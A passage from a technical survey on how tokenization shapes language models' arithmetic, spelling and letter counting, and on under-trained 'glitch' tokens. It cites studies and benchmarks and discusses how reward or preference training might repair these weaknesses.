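Singh and Strouse made the first controlled comparison of the two groupings, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because OpenAI's interface accepted only text, they inserted commas, as in 8,302,080, to force the digits to be grouped from the right. On 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

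Singh and Strouse tested whether commas helped because they are familiar or because the extra tokens give the model more computation. Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well as commas. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left added just as many tokens but often made results worse.

On a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 with left grouping got about 94 percent right when the total was as long as one of the addends, but 8.25 percent when it was longer than both. In nearly all the failures on longer totals, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 6 that moves from the first column into the second token. Accuracy had no clear relation to the number of carries, so the longer totals were not simply harder sums.

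The effect was weaker in GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model. They suggested that scale helps a model overcome the grouping. Zheng and colleagues found that the grouping still mattered in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model released a year later.

### Other ways to represent a number

Singh and Strouse called for a "gold experiment" that would train the same model with different number tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues ran one at small scale in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025). They trained models with 117 million parameters on web text and 30 million examples of each arithmetic task. Single-digit tokens consistently beat three-digit tokens but made sequences longer.

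They also compared three proposals that turn an entire number into one token and encode its value in the embedding. The simplest, xVal, multiplies a learned vector by the number. Because the values have to stay in a narrow range, xVal loses precision and did badly on every task.

FoNE represents a number by angles. On a dial that turns once every ten units, 7 is 0.7 of a turn and 5 is 0.5. Together they make 1.2 turns, which leaves the dial at 0.2, the position for 2, and 2 is the last digit of 12. Dials that turn once every hundred or thousand units supply the other digits. In symbols, with *b* setting the speed of a dial,

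$$e^{2\pi i b(x_1+x_2)} = e^{2\pi i b x_1}\cdot e^{2\pi i b x_2},$$

so addition needs no explicit carrying. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that a network would in effect have to recover the digits, multiply them and encode the result again, and FoNE models learned to add but struggled to multiply.

The paper's own method, BitTokens, represents each number with the 64 bits computers use to store decimal numbers: one for the sign, eleven for the scale and 52 for the digits. A separate output layer predicts the bits of the answer. With this method, the small models became nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing. Ordinary digit tokens did better at averaging several numbers, though, probably because writing a result digit by digit gives the model several steps of computation.

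These results may not carry over to general-purpose models. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* tested controlled digit grouping, single-token encodings and byte-level models, and found that none offered a better balance of arithmetic and general language ability than standard BPE. Its digit-grouping models came from distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one, so it remains unclear how a large model trained from the start with better groups would perform. *TokEval* did vary tokenizers in pretraining, and found that measures of digit handling correlated with task accuracy. One of its measures scores how often a tokenizer splits numbers at the thousands and millions.

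*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered numbers almost perfectly from the ordinary token embeddings of several open models, using the wave-like pattern that FoNE also relies on. OLMo 2 32B was an exception. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models process the units, tens and hundreds along separate pathways even when a number such as 347 is a single token. A model that reads 849 therefore usually has access to the digits 8, 4 and 9. The main difficulty with left grouping seems to be aligning those digits with the corresponding digits elsewhere, which a better embedding for 849 would not fix.

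### How well models calculate now

Kreitner and colleagues also tested large commercial and open models with and without written reasoning, on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, many of them decimals. They told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that the closed models used hidden tools. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, full reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, full reasoning | Tokens per multiplication |
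|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 | 21 → 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 | 101 → 11,901 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 | 12 → 6,921 |

Gemini's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and the other two models' tokenizers don't, but this difference doesn't consistently predict which model does better. Gemini's small lead in quick addition may also come from the roughly 100 tokens it wrote even at its lowest reasoning setting. With full reasoning, it was the weakest of the three.

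*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested three recent small models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three by four, and required immediate answers. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 percent right, Gemma 4 E2B 28.8 percent and Llama 3.2 3B 25.0 percent. Qwen and Gemma both give each digit its own token, so single-digit tokens are clearly not enough to make a model good at multiplying. Qwen's wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1 percent. When it got the tens digit wrong, it was still right about whether that digit was odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, against about 44 percent expected by chance. These errors look like imprecise calculation, since a model with single-digit tokens has no multi-digit groups to misalign.

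### What training can change

Preference or reward training can favour correct totals directly. It can also favour habits that make them more likely, such as rewriting numbers with commas, putting spaces between digits, working column by column or calling a calculator.

Either can work through reinforcement learning only if the model already succeeds sometimes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested this by pretraining models on multiplication examples, some with intermediate steps and some with only the answer. With five-digit numbers and steps in a quarter of the examples, the models' most likely answers were almost always wrong throughout pretraining. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy quickly, and responses grew longer as the models wrote out the steps more often. With seven-digit numbers and steps in only a tenth of the examples,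 the models hadn't learned the step-by-step method well enough in pretraining, and reinforcement learning failed in all three runs.

Studies of mathematical word problems suggest the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small Qwen model could, within 64 attempts, already solve all 29 of the problems it had appeared to solve only after reinforcement learning. Short training mostly taught answer formats. A longer run of 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and the study counts part of that increase as a real gain in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning selected and refined patterns from pretraining but did not create new ones. Neither study examined digit grouping, but restating a sum with commas is a pattern that pretraining text should already contain.

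Correct arithmetic is easy to reward because a program can check the answer. It is less clear whether preference fine-tuning changes how the model represents numbers. In principle it can, because there are only ten digit tokens, or 1,110 tokens of up to three digits. A modest set of arithmetic problems will include nearly all of them, so their embeddings will receive gradients. Better embeddings would help a little. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* traced some arithmetic errors to imprecise embeddings and raised accuracy by moving these closer to the model's general pattern, but it did so by editing the embeddings directly rather than through preference training.

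The existing evidence suggests that training mostly works around the problem without removing it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama model that Zheng and colleagues tested had all been through post-training, and all still did much better when someone regrouped the digits for them. Singh and Strouse also prompted GPT-3.5 to repeat each problem with commas before answering, and it then did nearly as well as when the commas were already there. So the model could convert between groupings in writing but did not do so internally. GPT-5's multiplication scores show a similar gap between working in writing and answering immediately. They are weaker evidence about the tokenizer, because multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes many steps however the digits are grouped.

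A better test would measure the gain from regrouping digits before and after preference training on arithmetic. If the gain shrank when the model answered immediately, the training would have changed the calculation itself. If it shrank only when the model could write out its work, the training would have taught a workaround. OLMo 2 would suit this test because its base, SFT, DPO and final versions are all available, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

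Training a model to repeat the problem with commas before answering may generalize better than correcting particular totals, because inserting commas is the same operation for every number. GPT-3.5 improved much less when it only wrote its answer with commas, without first repeating the problem. A rater who likes tidy numbers might reward both kinds of response equally, and training would then do little to favour the one that helps.

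*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* argues that tokenization also limits step-by-step reasoning, because the steps themselves consist of tokens. This limit is less severe for numbers, since a model can set its own digit groups by writing separators. Calculators don't avoid the tokenizer completely either. *IGC* (2025), which builds a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, has to extract digits from groups formed from the left and then shift them according to the number's length. An external calculator doesn't need this step because it receives text, but the model still has to call it when needed and copy the numbers correctly.

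### Quick answers, dates and identifiers

Reasoning and tools have largely made digit grouping irrelevant for someone who asks a strong model for a sum and can wait for the answer. Some well-known failures have also disappeared. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes a time when leading models could not identify the larger of 9.9 and 9.11. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 picked the largest or smallest number from a list 98.8 percent of the time with minimal reasoning.

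Kreitner and colleagues call reasoning chains and tools "crutches". GPT-5 used about 400 times as many tokens to multiply with full reasoning as without it, which is hard to justify for one figure among hundreds in a table. A model that mentions a percentage change in a summary may also not treat it as a calculation.

Numbers in unfamiliar forms also remain difficult. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models the same arithmetic in 20 other numeral scripts, and accuracy fell by about 66 to 87 percent on average, depending on the model. In their statistical model, which leaves out Gemini, each extra token per digit lowers the odds of a right answer by about 18 percent. Malayalam numerals lower the odds by about 96 percent even after adjusting for the number of tokens, so unfamiliarity appears to matter far more than fragmentation. All four models could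 convert Malayalam numerals to ordinary digits without error when asked. Of the changes the researchers tried, adding a table of equivalent digits to the prompt helped most. Preference training could plausibly teach models to convert numerals before calculating, but nobody has shown that it does.

Grouping digits from the right, so that thousands line up, doesn't help with dates. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312, which becomes 202 + 503 + 12. Grouping from the right would produce 20 + 250 + 312, which is no better because it also splits the year. The paper found that heavier fragmentation was associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as historical ones, and that larger models joined the pieces in earlier layers. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong link between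 fragmentation and errors only in languages with little training text. The link was much weaker in English, German and Chinese, perhaps because models have seen the same fragments often enough to learn what they mean.

Identifiers such as telephone and account numbers have no place value, so grouping their digits from the right is no more meaningful than grouping them from the left. But grouping from the left can hide a match. The number 4015550123 becomes 401 555 012 3, and the same number with a 1 in front becomes 140 155 501 23, which shares no tokens with it. With grouping from the right, only the first token changes, from 4 to 14. A model with tools could compare the two exactly, provided it runs the comparison instead of assuming that the numbers differ.

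## Letters and spelling

A tokenizer that groups digits in threes needs only 1,110 number tokens, and all of them appear often in training data. Spelling is a larger problem because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of multi-letter tokens, and people seldom write about the letters inside them.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str + aw + berry when no space comes before it. The network receives three vocabulary numbers, which don't indicate that the word contains an r. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "book" and "cook", which differ by one letter but are entries 3092 and 171691 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, so the model has to learn that they are similar.

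A language model also has to learn the spelling of many words more than once. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens to encode them.

### How models learn spelling from text

Irregular text gives a model some clues about spelling. A typo such as "strawbery", a hyphen at the end of a line or a spelled-out "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" makes the tokenizer use different and often shorter tokens. The context still indicates the same word, so a model predicts such passages better if it has linked the word's usual tokens to their letters.

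Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The probe was more accurate on larger models. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, later pointed out that the best-known accuracies from that study cover only the letter z. For all letters, and with tokens of matched length, they measured 84.0 percent accuracy for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 75.5 percent for GPT-2, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

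Sato and Sasano also trained small models on altered text to find out where the information comes from. Their probe reached 66.7 percent accuracy on normal English. When they replaced every token with a fixed random string, which preserved the grammar but broke the connection between spelling and meaning, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. Much of the information therefore comes from regularities of English, such as plurals in -s and adverbs in -ly.

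Another version of the experiment replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, so the text had no spelling patterns. The probe still reached 58.2 percent with a BPE tokenizer, but only 50.0 percent when each whole word was a token. BPE tends to split words between two letters whose merge is low on its list, so adjacent tokens reveal something about the letters at their edges.

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) trained small models on synthetic tasks such as removing a letter or reversing a word. Accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens, roughly in proportion to √(*VK*) for *V* tokens of *K* letters each. By this rule, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 of the same length would make the rise take √8, or about 2.8, times as long. Larger models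 learned sooner. With 8,192 four-letter tokens, a model with 10 million parameters had not learned the letter tasks after 750,000 steps, while one with 150 million began to learn them after 81,000.

The effect of vocabulary size is less clear in full-sized models, which differ in many other ways. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three examples, then asked them to spell single tokens of five or more letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 percent correctly. Amber had the lowest score, 58.9 percent, although its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was the smallest.

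### Where the letters are stored

Hiraoka and Inui's probes correctly predicted a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80 percent of the time in the three models with large vocabularies. Accuracy fell steadily for later letters. But in the upper layers, the probes could predict nearly every letter just before the model wrote it. The model seems to reconstruct most of a token's spelling as it writes, instead of reading it directly from the embedding.

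*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. The study tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One probe read the word's own tokens in a sentence that asked nothing about it, and another read the position where the model was about to answer a question about its letters. About 70 percent of the signal at the word was already in the embeddings. Acharya and colleagues did not restrict their words to single tokens, and a final token such as "s" reveals the last letter, which may explain why their result suggests that embeddings hold more letter information than Hiraoka and Inui's does.

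The signal at the answer position grew reliably with model size, but the stored signal did not. The table shows how much better the probe for a word's last letter did than a baseline given only simple features such as word length.

| Model | At the word | At the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 30.7 points | 25.7 points |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 34.4 points | 43.4 points |

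The growth came from the second half of the layers. Within this range, larger models seem to differ mainly in how they use letter information when a question requires it. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late signal is a calculation or only a clearer format for information the model already had.

### Two benchmarks

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) is a benchmark that compares spelling with other uses of the same knowledge. Models must spell a word, join letters back into a word, say whether a word contains a given letter, and choose which of two words is closer in spelling to a third. They must also insert, delete, substitute and swap letters. Most tasks have a version with words in a sentence instead of letters in a word, to check that the model understands the instruction.

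The models, with 7 to 132 billion parameters, spelled well but did much worse at almost everything else involving letters. Cohere's Command-R+ scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. It deleted letters correctly 72 percent of the time, but the test used only the 1,000 most frequent words. On most tasks, models did at least as well with random strings of consonants as with words, though their tokenizers split the strings into pieces averaging 1.6 letters, compared with 5.4 for words. Since random strings are less familiar than words, this suggests that long tokens were part of the difficulty.

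CharBench, which Uzan and Pinter released in August 2025, tests how well models count and locate characters in strings of four to ten characters. Its prompt restricts the answer to a number, so the model has no room to spell the word out. Positions start from 0, and scores are percentages.

| Task | Example | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
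| Count different letters | "balloon": 5 | 65.5 | 57.3 | 48.0 |
| Find the first occurrence | e in "cheese": 2 | 64.7 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| Find the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 63.1 | 38.7 | 32.4 |

The famous strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. Different models also tended to miscount different words, so one model's wrong answer is little evidence of how other models will do on the same question.

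All seven models are now old. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading models answered the strawberry question correctly but failed on variants. Gemini answered incorrectly when given an extra r and a distracting remark in parentheses, and made-up words also caused errors. The team picked these examples from a few attempts, so they don't show how common such failures were.

On a single try, the five best models of late 2026 correctly answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86 percent. People working with pen and paper, without a character counter, correctly answered 90.8 percent of the 136 original questions the benchmark was built from. These scores cover far more than spelling. Visual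 perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, so text questions of every kind made up only about a quarter.

### Knowing letters, using them and writing them out

A model may have information about a token's letters, use that information to answer in one step, or spell the word out and work from the separate letters. CUTE shows that a model that spells well may still be unable to edit a word.

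Rabe and colleagues' main experiment supports the same conclusion. They added a description of each token's bytes to its input embedding and trained a small model with about 800 million parameters. This raised accuracy on letter counting from 12.6 to 27.4 percent, and on naming the letter at a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 percent. The model still failed every time it had to reverse a word.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* proposes a more specific reason for failures in one-step counting. Its probes found the correct count in the early and middle layers of models that answered wrongly. The researchers then copied internal vectors from one prompt's run into another's to see which parts of the network affected the answer. A few components in the last layers lowered the score of the correct count. This pattern appeared in base and instruction-tuned models, and in models with 2 and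 9 billion parameters.

If this is right, preference training would only have to stop the last layers from overriding a correct count, not teach these models any letters. But a probe can also exploit shortcuts such as word length, since a longer word tends to contain more of any given letter. Acharya and colleagues found that their own counting probes showed nothing beyond such shortcuts until they chose words that ruled the shortcuts out. The April study kept training and test words separate, which prevents memorization but doesn't rule out these shortcuts.

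A model can avoid much of the difficulty by writing the word out letter by letter before counting. Llama 3 8B spells 94.4 percent of tokens correctly, so it would spell a two-token word correctly about 89 percent of the time. It would still have to count correctly, but the letters would be listed in its context. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) for the finding that explicit reasoning reliably makes models count letters correctly, while scale and fine-tuning do not.

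Reward training seems most likely to improve this third ability. Suppose a model spells the word out in 10 percent of its responses and gets 90 percent of those right, but only 40 percent of the rest. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. On average, responses that spell the word out score 0.45 above this, and the others score 0.05 below it. Training therefore makes spelling out more common, even though the program checks only the final number. The same method also applies to any word the model can spell.

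Preference pairs can also teach a model to spell out a word before counting its letters, if the preferred response does this and the rejected one immediately gives a wrong count. If both responses spell the word identically and differ only in the count, DPO mainly trains the choice of digit. Raters who like short answers would push the model to skip the spelling.

One-step answers are harder to improve in a way that generalizes, because the model may simply learn which digit goes with each word. The instruction-tuned models in the April study were no better than the base models. But ordinary instruction data probably contain few letter questions, so this result is weak evidence about training on such questions.

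Preference fine-tuning is least likely to change the spelling information stored in token embeddings. Most of that information comes from pretraining, and preference data contain only some of the tokens in the vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could teach the spelling of every token more directly.

### One famous word or a general repair

A correct answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence of any of these abilities. Rabe and colleagues suspect that developers trained recent models on that exact question, citing the models' responses from January 2026. Testing other words would distinguish a memorized answer from counting. Researchers also need tasks that were absent from the training data to find out whether training has improved the use of letters more broadly.

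Fine-tuning can greatly improve accuracy on many strings at once. *StringLLM* (2024) trained three models on string-processing tasks and had them answer by writing code. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on random strings rose from 14.5 to 68.5 percent. Averaged over three kinds of strings, the models gained 39 to 57 points, while their average scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points. Code works on characters, so the training fixed the models' method, much like teaching them to use a calculator for sums. These results do not show that the models got better at handling letters without code.

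StochasTok targets the stored knowledge instead. It tokenizes text normally, then repeatedly picks a token at random and, where possible, splits it into two shorter vocabulary entries that together spell the same string. At the usual setting of 0.1, it attempts 100 splits in a 1,000-token passage. The model might read "example" as one token in one place and as exam + ple in another, and so learn that they are equivalent.

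Sims and colleagues pretrained a model with 50 million parameters this way and compared it with one trained on normal tokens. They then fine-tuned both, with normal tokens, on LangGame, a set of multiple-choice questions such as which of four words has the most n's, ends in "ad" or is shortest. The model pretrained on split tokens quickly became nearly perfect, while the other never reached high accuracy. The two did about equally well on general language benchmarks.

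The researchers also trained the models to find strings up to half the length of the word containing them, then tested them on longer strings. The StochasTok model remained nearly perfect, whereas the ordinary model did clearly worse than it had on shorter ones. This is better evidence of a general repair than accuracy on new words alone, although finding longer strings is still very similar to the training task.

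Developers can apply the method to a model that has already been pretrained. After 30,000 steps of normal pretraining, another 2,000 steps with split tokens were enough for the small model to learn LangGame almost perfectly. A similar treatment helped GPT-2.

Larger models may have less need for random token splits in pretraining. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a model with 50 million parameters needed them to do well, but a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned LangGame from ordinary fine-tuning. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 83.8 percent right after only reading ten solved examples, and splitting the tokens in those examples raised its score to as much as 87.0 percent. The larger model evidently had much of the necessary knowledge already, which gives preference or reward training the best chance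 of bringing it out.

### Where spelling matters

People ask for many things that depend on letters without mentioning them. Edman and colleagues list word puzzles, alliteration and ciphers, and to a lesser extent code completion and spelling correction. Hardly anyone needs a language model to count r's, which a line of code does better, but in most of these other cases the user would not think to ask for a spelled-out word or a program.

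How much reward training can help depends on what a program can check. A crossword answer must have the right length and match the letters already in the grid. An anagram must use the same letters as the original. Both checks are simple and leave the model free to write out the letters while it searches for an answer.

Rhyme is less straightforward because it depends on sound. "Cough" and "though" share their last four letters but don't rhyme, so a model that spelled every word perfectly could still get rhymes wrong. Fine-tuning could use a pronunciation dictionary to reward correct rhymes between common words, but people would have to judge rhymes that involve invented names or regional accents.

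Whether a model should correct a typo depends on the context. A model editing prose should usually change "recieve" to "receive", but if a programmer has named a variable "recieve", the model needs to repeat the misspelling exactly. If it corrects the name in one line and not in another, the program may stop working. Tests can catch this, so reinforcement learning on code already penalizes some spelling errors, even without spelling exercises.

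Copying a person's name also requires exact letters, and a model's knowledge of familiar words can cause errors. When Edman and colleagues asked models to join separated consonants, some occasionally produced real words instead, such as "conquer" for "c q n r w". A model could make the same kind of substitution when copying an unusual surname. If the name is in the prompt, a program can compare the model's spelling with the original and penalize any difference.

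## Under-trained tokens and rare names

A model should be able to copy an unusual surname from a prompt if the tokenizer splits it into common pieces, because the model has seen each piece many times. Copying can be harder when the whole name is one token that the model almost never saw in training. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, has a single token for " davidjl", with a leading space. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, describes GPT-4 writing "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when told to repeat it. The string may come from a Reddit user, davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. It was apparently frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model.

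An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that appeared rarely or never in the training data. Researchers call it a glitch token if it makes the model misbehave. A rare name split into several tokens presents a different problem, because the tokens are common in the training data but seldom appear in that combination.

### How a token misses its training

Tokens are usually under-trained because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different collections of text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in a wide range of open models, some of which shared a tokenizer but not their training data. For each model, they tested the 2 percent of the vocabulary that seemed most likely to be under-trained.

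| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer, the GPT-NeoX model and Pythia were all trained on the same dataset, the Pile. OLMo reused the tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had about thirteen times as many under-trained tokens as Pythia, a model of similar size.

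A single document can create a bad token. In the public data behind the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, Land and Bartolo found a file that demonstrates very long Java variable names by repeating placeholder Latin text. BPE counted the repetitions and turned parts of the string into tokens. Land and Bartolo suggest capping how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

Merging also leaves fragments like "safeguar" in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username " TheNitromeFan" and its fragment " TheNitrome". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name appears, so the model almost never receives the shorter one. This happens even when the model and tokenizer are trained on the same text.

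### Finding them in the embeddings

In models with separate input and output tables, the length, or norm, of a token's row in the input table is a simple test for under-training. In pretraining, as in preference training, a token that never appears gets no gradient in the input table. If the optimizer also uses weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, the token's row drifts towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes 0.003 percent of the row's length, so about 5 percent is left after 100,000 steps.

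For models that use one table for both, Land and Bartolo look at direction instead. Every training step lowers the score of every token that wasn't the right one. Tokens that are never right all get similar pushes, so their output embeddings end up pointing the same way. The researchers average the rows of some entries known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference vector *u*. They then compute the cosine distance of each token's row *w_i* from it:

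$$d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A distance near 0 means the token looks like one that never appeared in the model's training data. Suspected tokens are then tested with repetitive prompts that make ordinary tokens very likely. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 percent on every prompt.

The method could be checked on OLMo because its developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. The embedding measures followed those counts closely, from tokens that never occurred up to the most common ones. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on the whole OLMo vocabulary, about nine in ten of the confirmed under-trained tokens were among the 2 percent with the most suspicious embedding scores.

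Tests in 2024, whose counts are now dated, typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 percent of a vocabulary as under-trained, including 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. Gemma 2B had 3,161 such tokens and Gemma 7B had 800 with the same tokenizer, so the number also depends on the model. Among closed models, some suspect strings caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 family, which appears to have a different tokenizer.

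OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 made the same inspection possible for its o200k vocabulary. About 936 rows of the embedding table have very low norms, around 2, while the row for " code" has a norm of 244. Nearly all of these rows belong to reserved special tokens or to bytes that never appear in valid text. Such tokens are harmless in practice because users can't normally type them.

The troublesome entries in that vocabulary include many phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, along with words from Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Some of these have unusually high norms, and nobody has explained why. When asked in September 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5, which shares the vocabulary, answered with the Malayalam word for "people". It seems to have learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it.

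GPT-5 also tried to translate 49 of the Chinese tokens with the highest norms, four times each. It translated 18 correctly every time and 19 not once. Claude 4, a control with a different tokenizer, translated all 49 correctly. A low norm is therefore good evidence that a token is under-trained, but a high norm doesn't mean the model can use the token.

### Testing the whole vocabulary

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) identified glitch tokens by testing model behaviour rather than examining embeddings. They asked each of ten chat models to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it character by character and count its characters. An entry that fails any of the three tests counts as a glitch token. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17 percent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's.

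These figures are far above the 1 percent of 2024 mainly because the definition is so broad. Models often misspell or miscount the letters of tokens they have met millions of times. Tang and colleagues also give counts for narrower definitions, which come to the following shares of each vocabulary:

| An entry counts if the model fails | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.1% | 6.8% |
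| Repetition or spelling | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Repetition, spelling or length | 17.2% | 11.9% |

Even the repetition test is easier to fail than the 2024 check. It uses one prompt and requires an exact match, so an answer that drops a leading space could fail, whereas Land and Bartolo counted a failure only when the token's probability was near zero on several prompts. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has the same vocabulary as the 8B model, fails on 28 percent fewer entries. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 2 models had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of about 34 percent. Many of these failures therefore depend on how well a particular model can use a token, and "glitch token" in this sense is a much broader category than "under-trained token".

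Strange output is not a reliable sign of an under-trained token or a rare name. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as a recent case, but that post is about a prompt that read "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author thinks Claude was continuing what looked like an unfinished message.

Glitch tokens matter more in some kinds of text than in others. They appeared in only 1.9 percent of the questions in four standard benchmarks, but in 7.6 percent of a set of programming problems. They are often identifiers or product names. In one example, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly described an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts.

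### Repair by substitution

One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge that creates it, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in two pieces. When Tang and colleagues did this for all the glitch tokens, it fixed 36.82 percent of them in Llama and 40.73 percent in Qwen, but broke 9.73 and 6.48 percent of the normal tokens. Because normal tokens are much more numerous, the change broke more tokens in Llama (about 10,300) than it fixed (about 8,100).

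Removing a glitch token's merge can hurt a model because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but BPE also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without the merge that forms "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, which the model handles worse.

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged. For each glitch token, it searches the vocabulary for other sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, estimates which are most promising, and tries up to eight on the model. It keeps the best one if it also passes a separate set of prompts. When the model is in use, a small program swaps in these replacements wherever the glitch tokens appear in the input. The text stays the same, and "Infrastructure" remains a single token.

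This method fixed an average of 85.10 percent of glitch tokens across the ten models. Splitting each token into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54 percent on the three models tested, so exposing the letters doesn't fully explain the gain. The search uses the same three kinds of task as the final test, although with different wording, so performance on other tasks is more informative.

There the gains were smaller but still large. On 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens for each of five models, the share of relevant answers to questions about a named entity rose from 43.7 to 69.3 percent. Exact copying of a sentence containing the token rose from 39.5 to 65.7 percent, and correct use of it as a name in code from 52.6 to 68.3 percent. The first result means that the models often had relevant information about the entity but could not reach it through the bad token. (A judge model scored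 relevance to the entity, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.)

On the standard benchmarks, by contrast, substitution changed the outcome of only 7 of the 489 questions it affected, five for the better and two for the worse, because most questions can be answered without the replaced token.

### What post-training leaves in place

All ten models answered in chat format, and several are explicitly labelled as instruction-tuned. Each still had thousands of failures after whatever post-training it had received, which isn't surprising because preference data seldom contain these strings. Reasoning models have the same problem. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a search of those two models in which the token " Nameeee" came back as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

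Tang and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from these results how many failures post-training had removed, or whether it had created any. We could find out both by comparing base and chat versions on the same three tests, if the base version got a few solved examples in its prompt instead of instructions.

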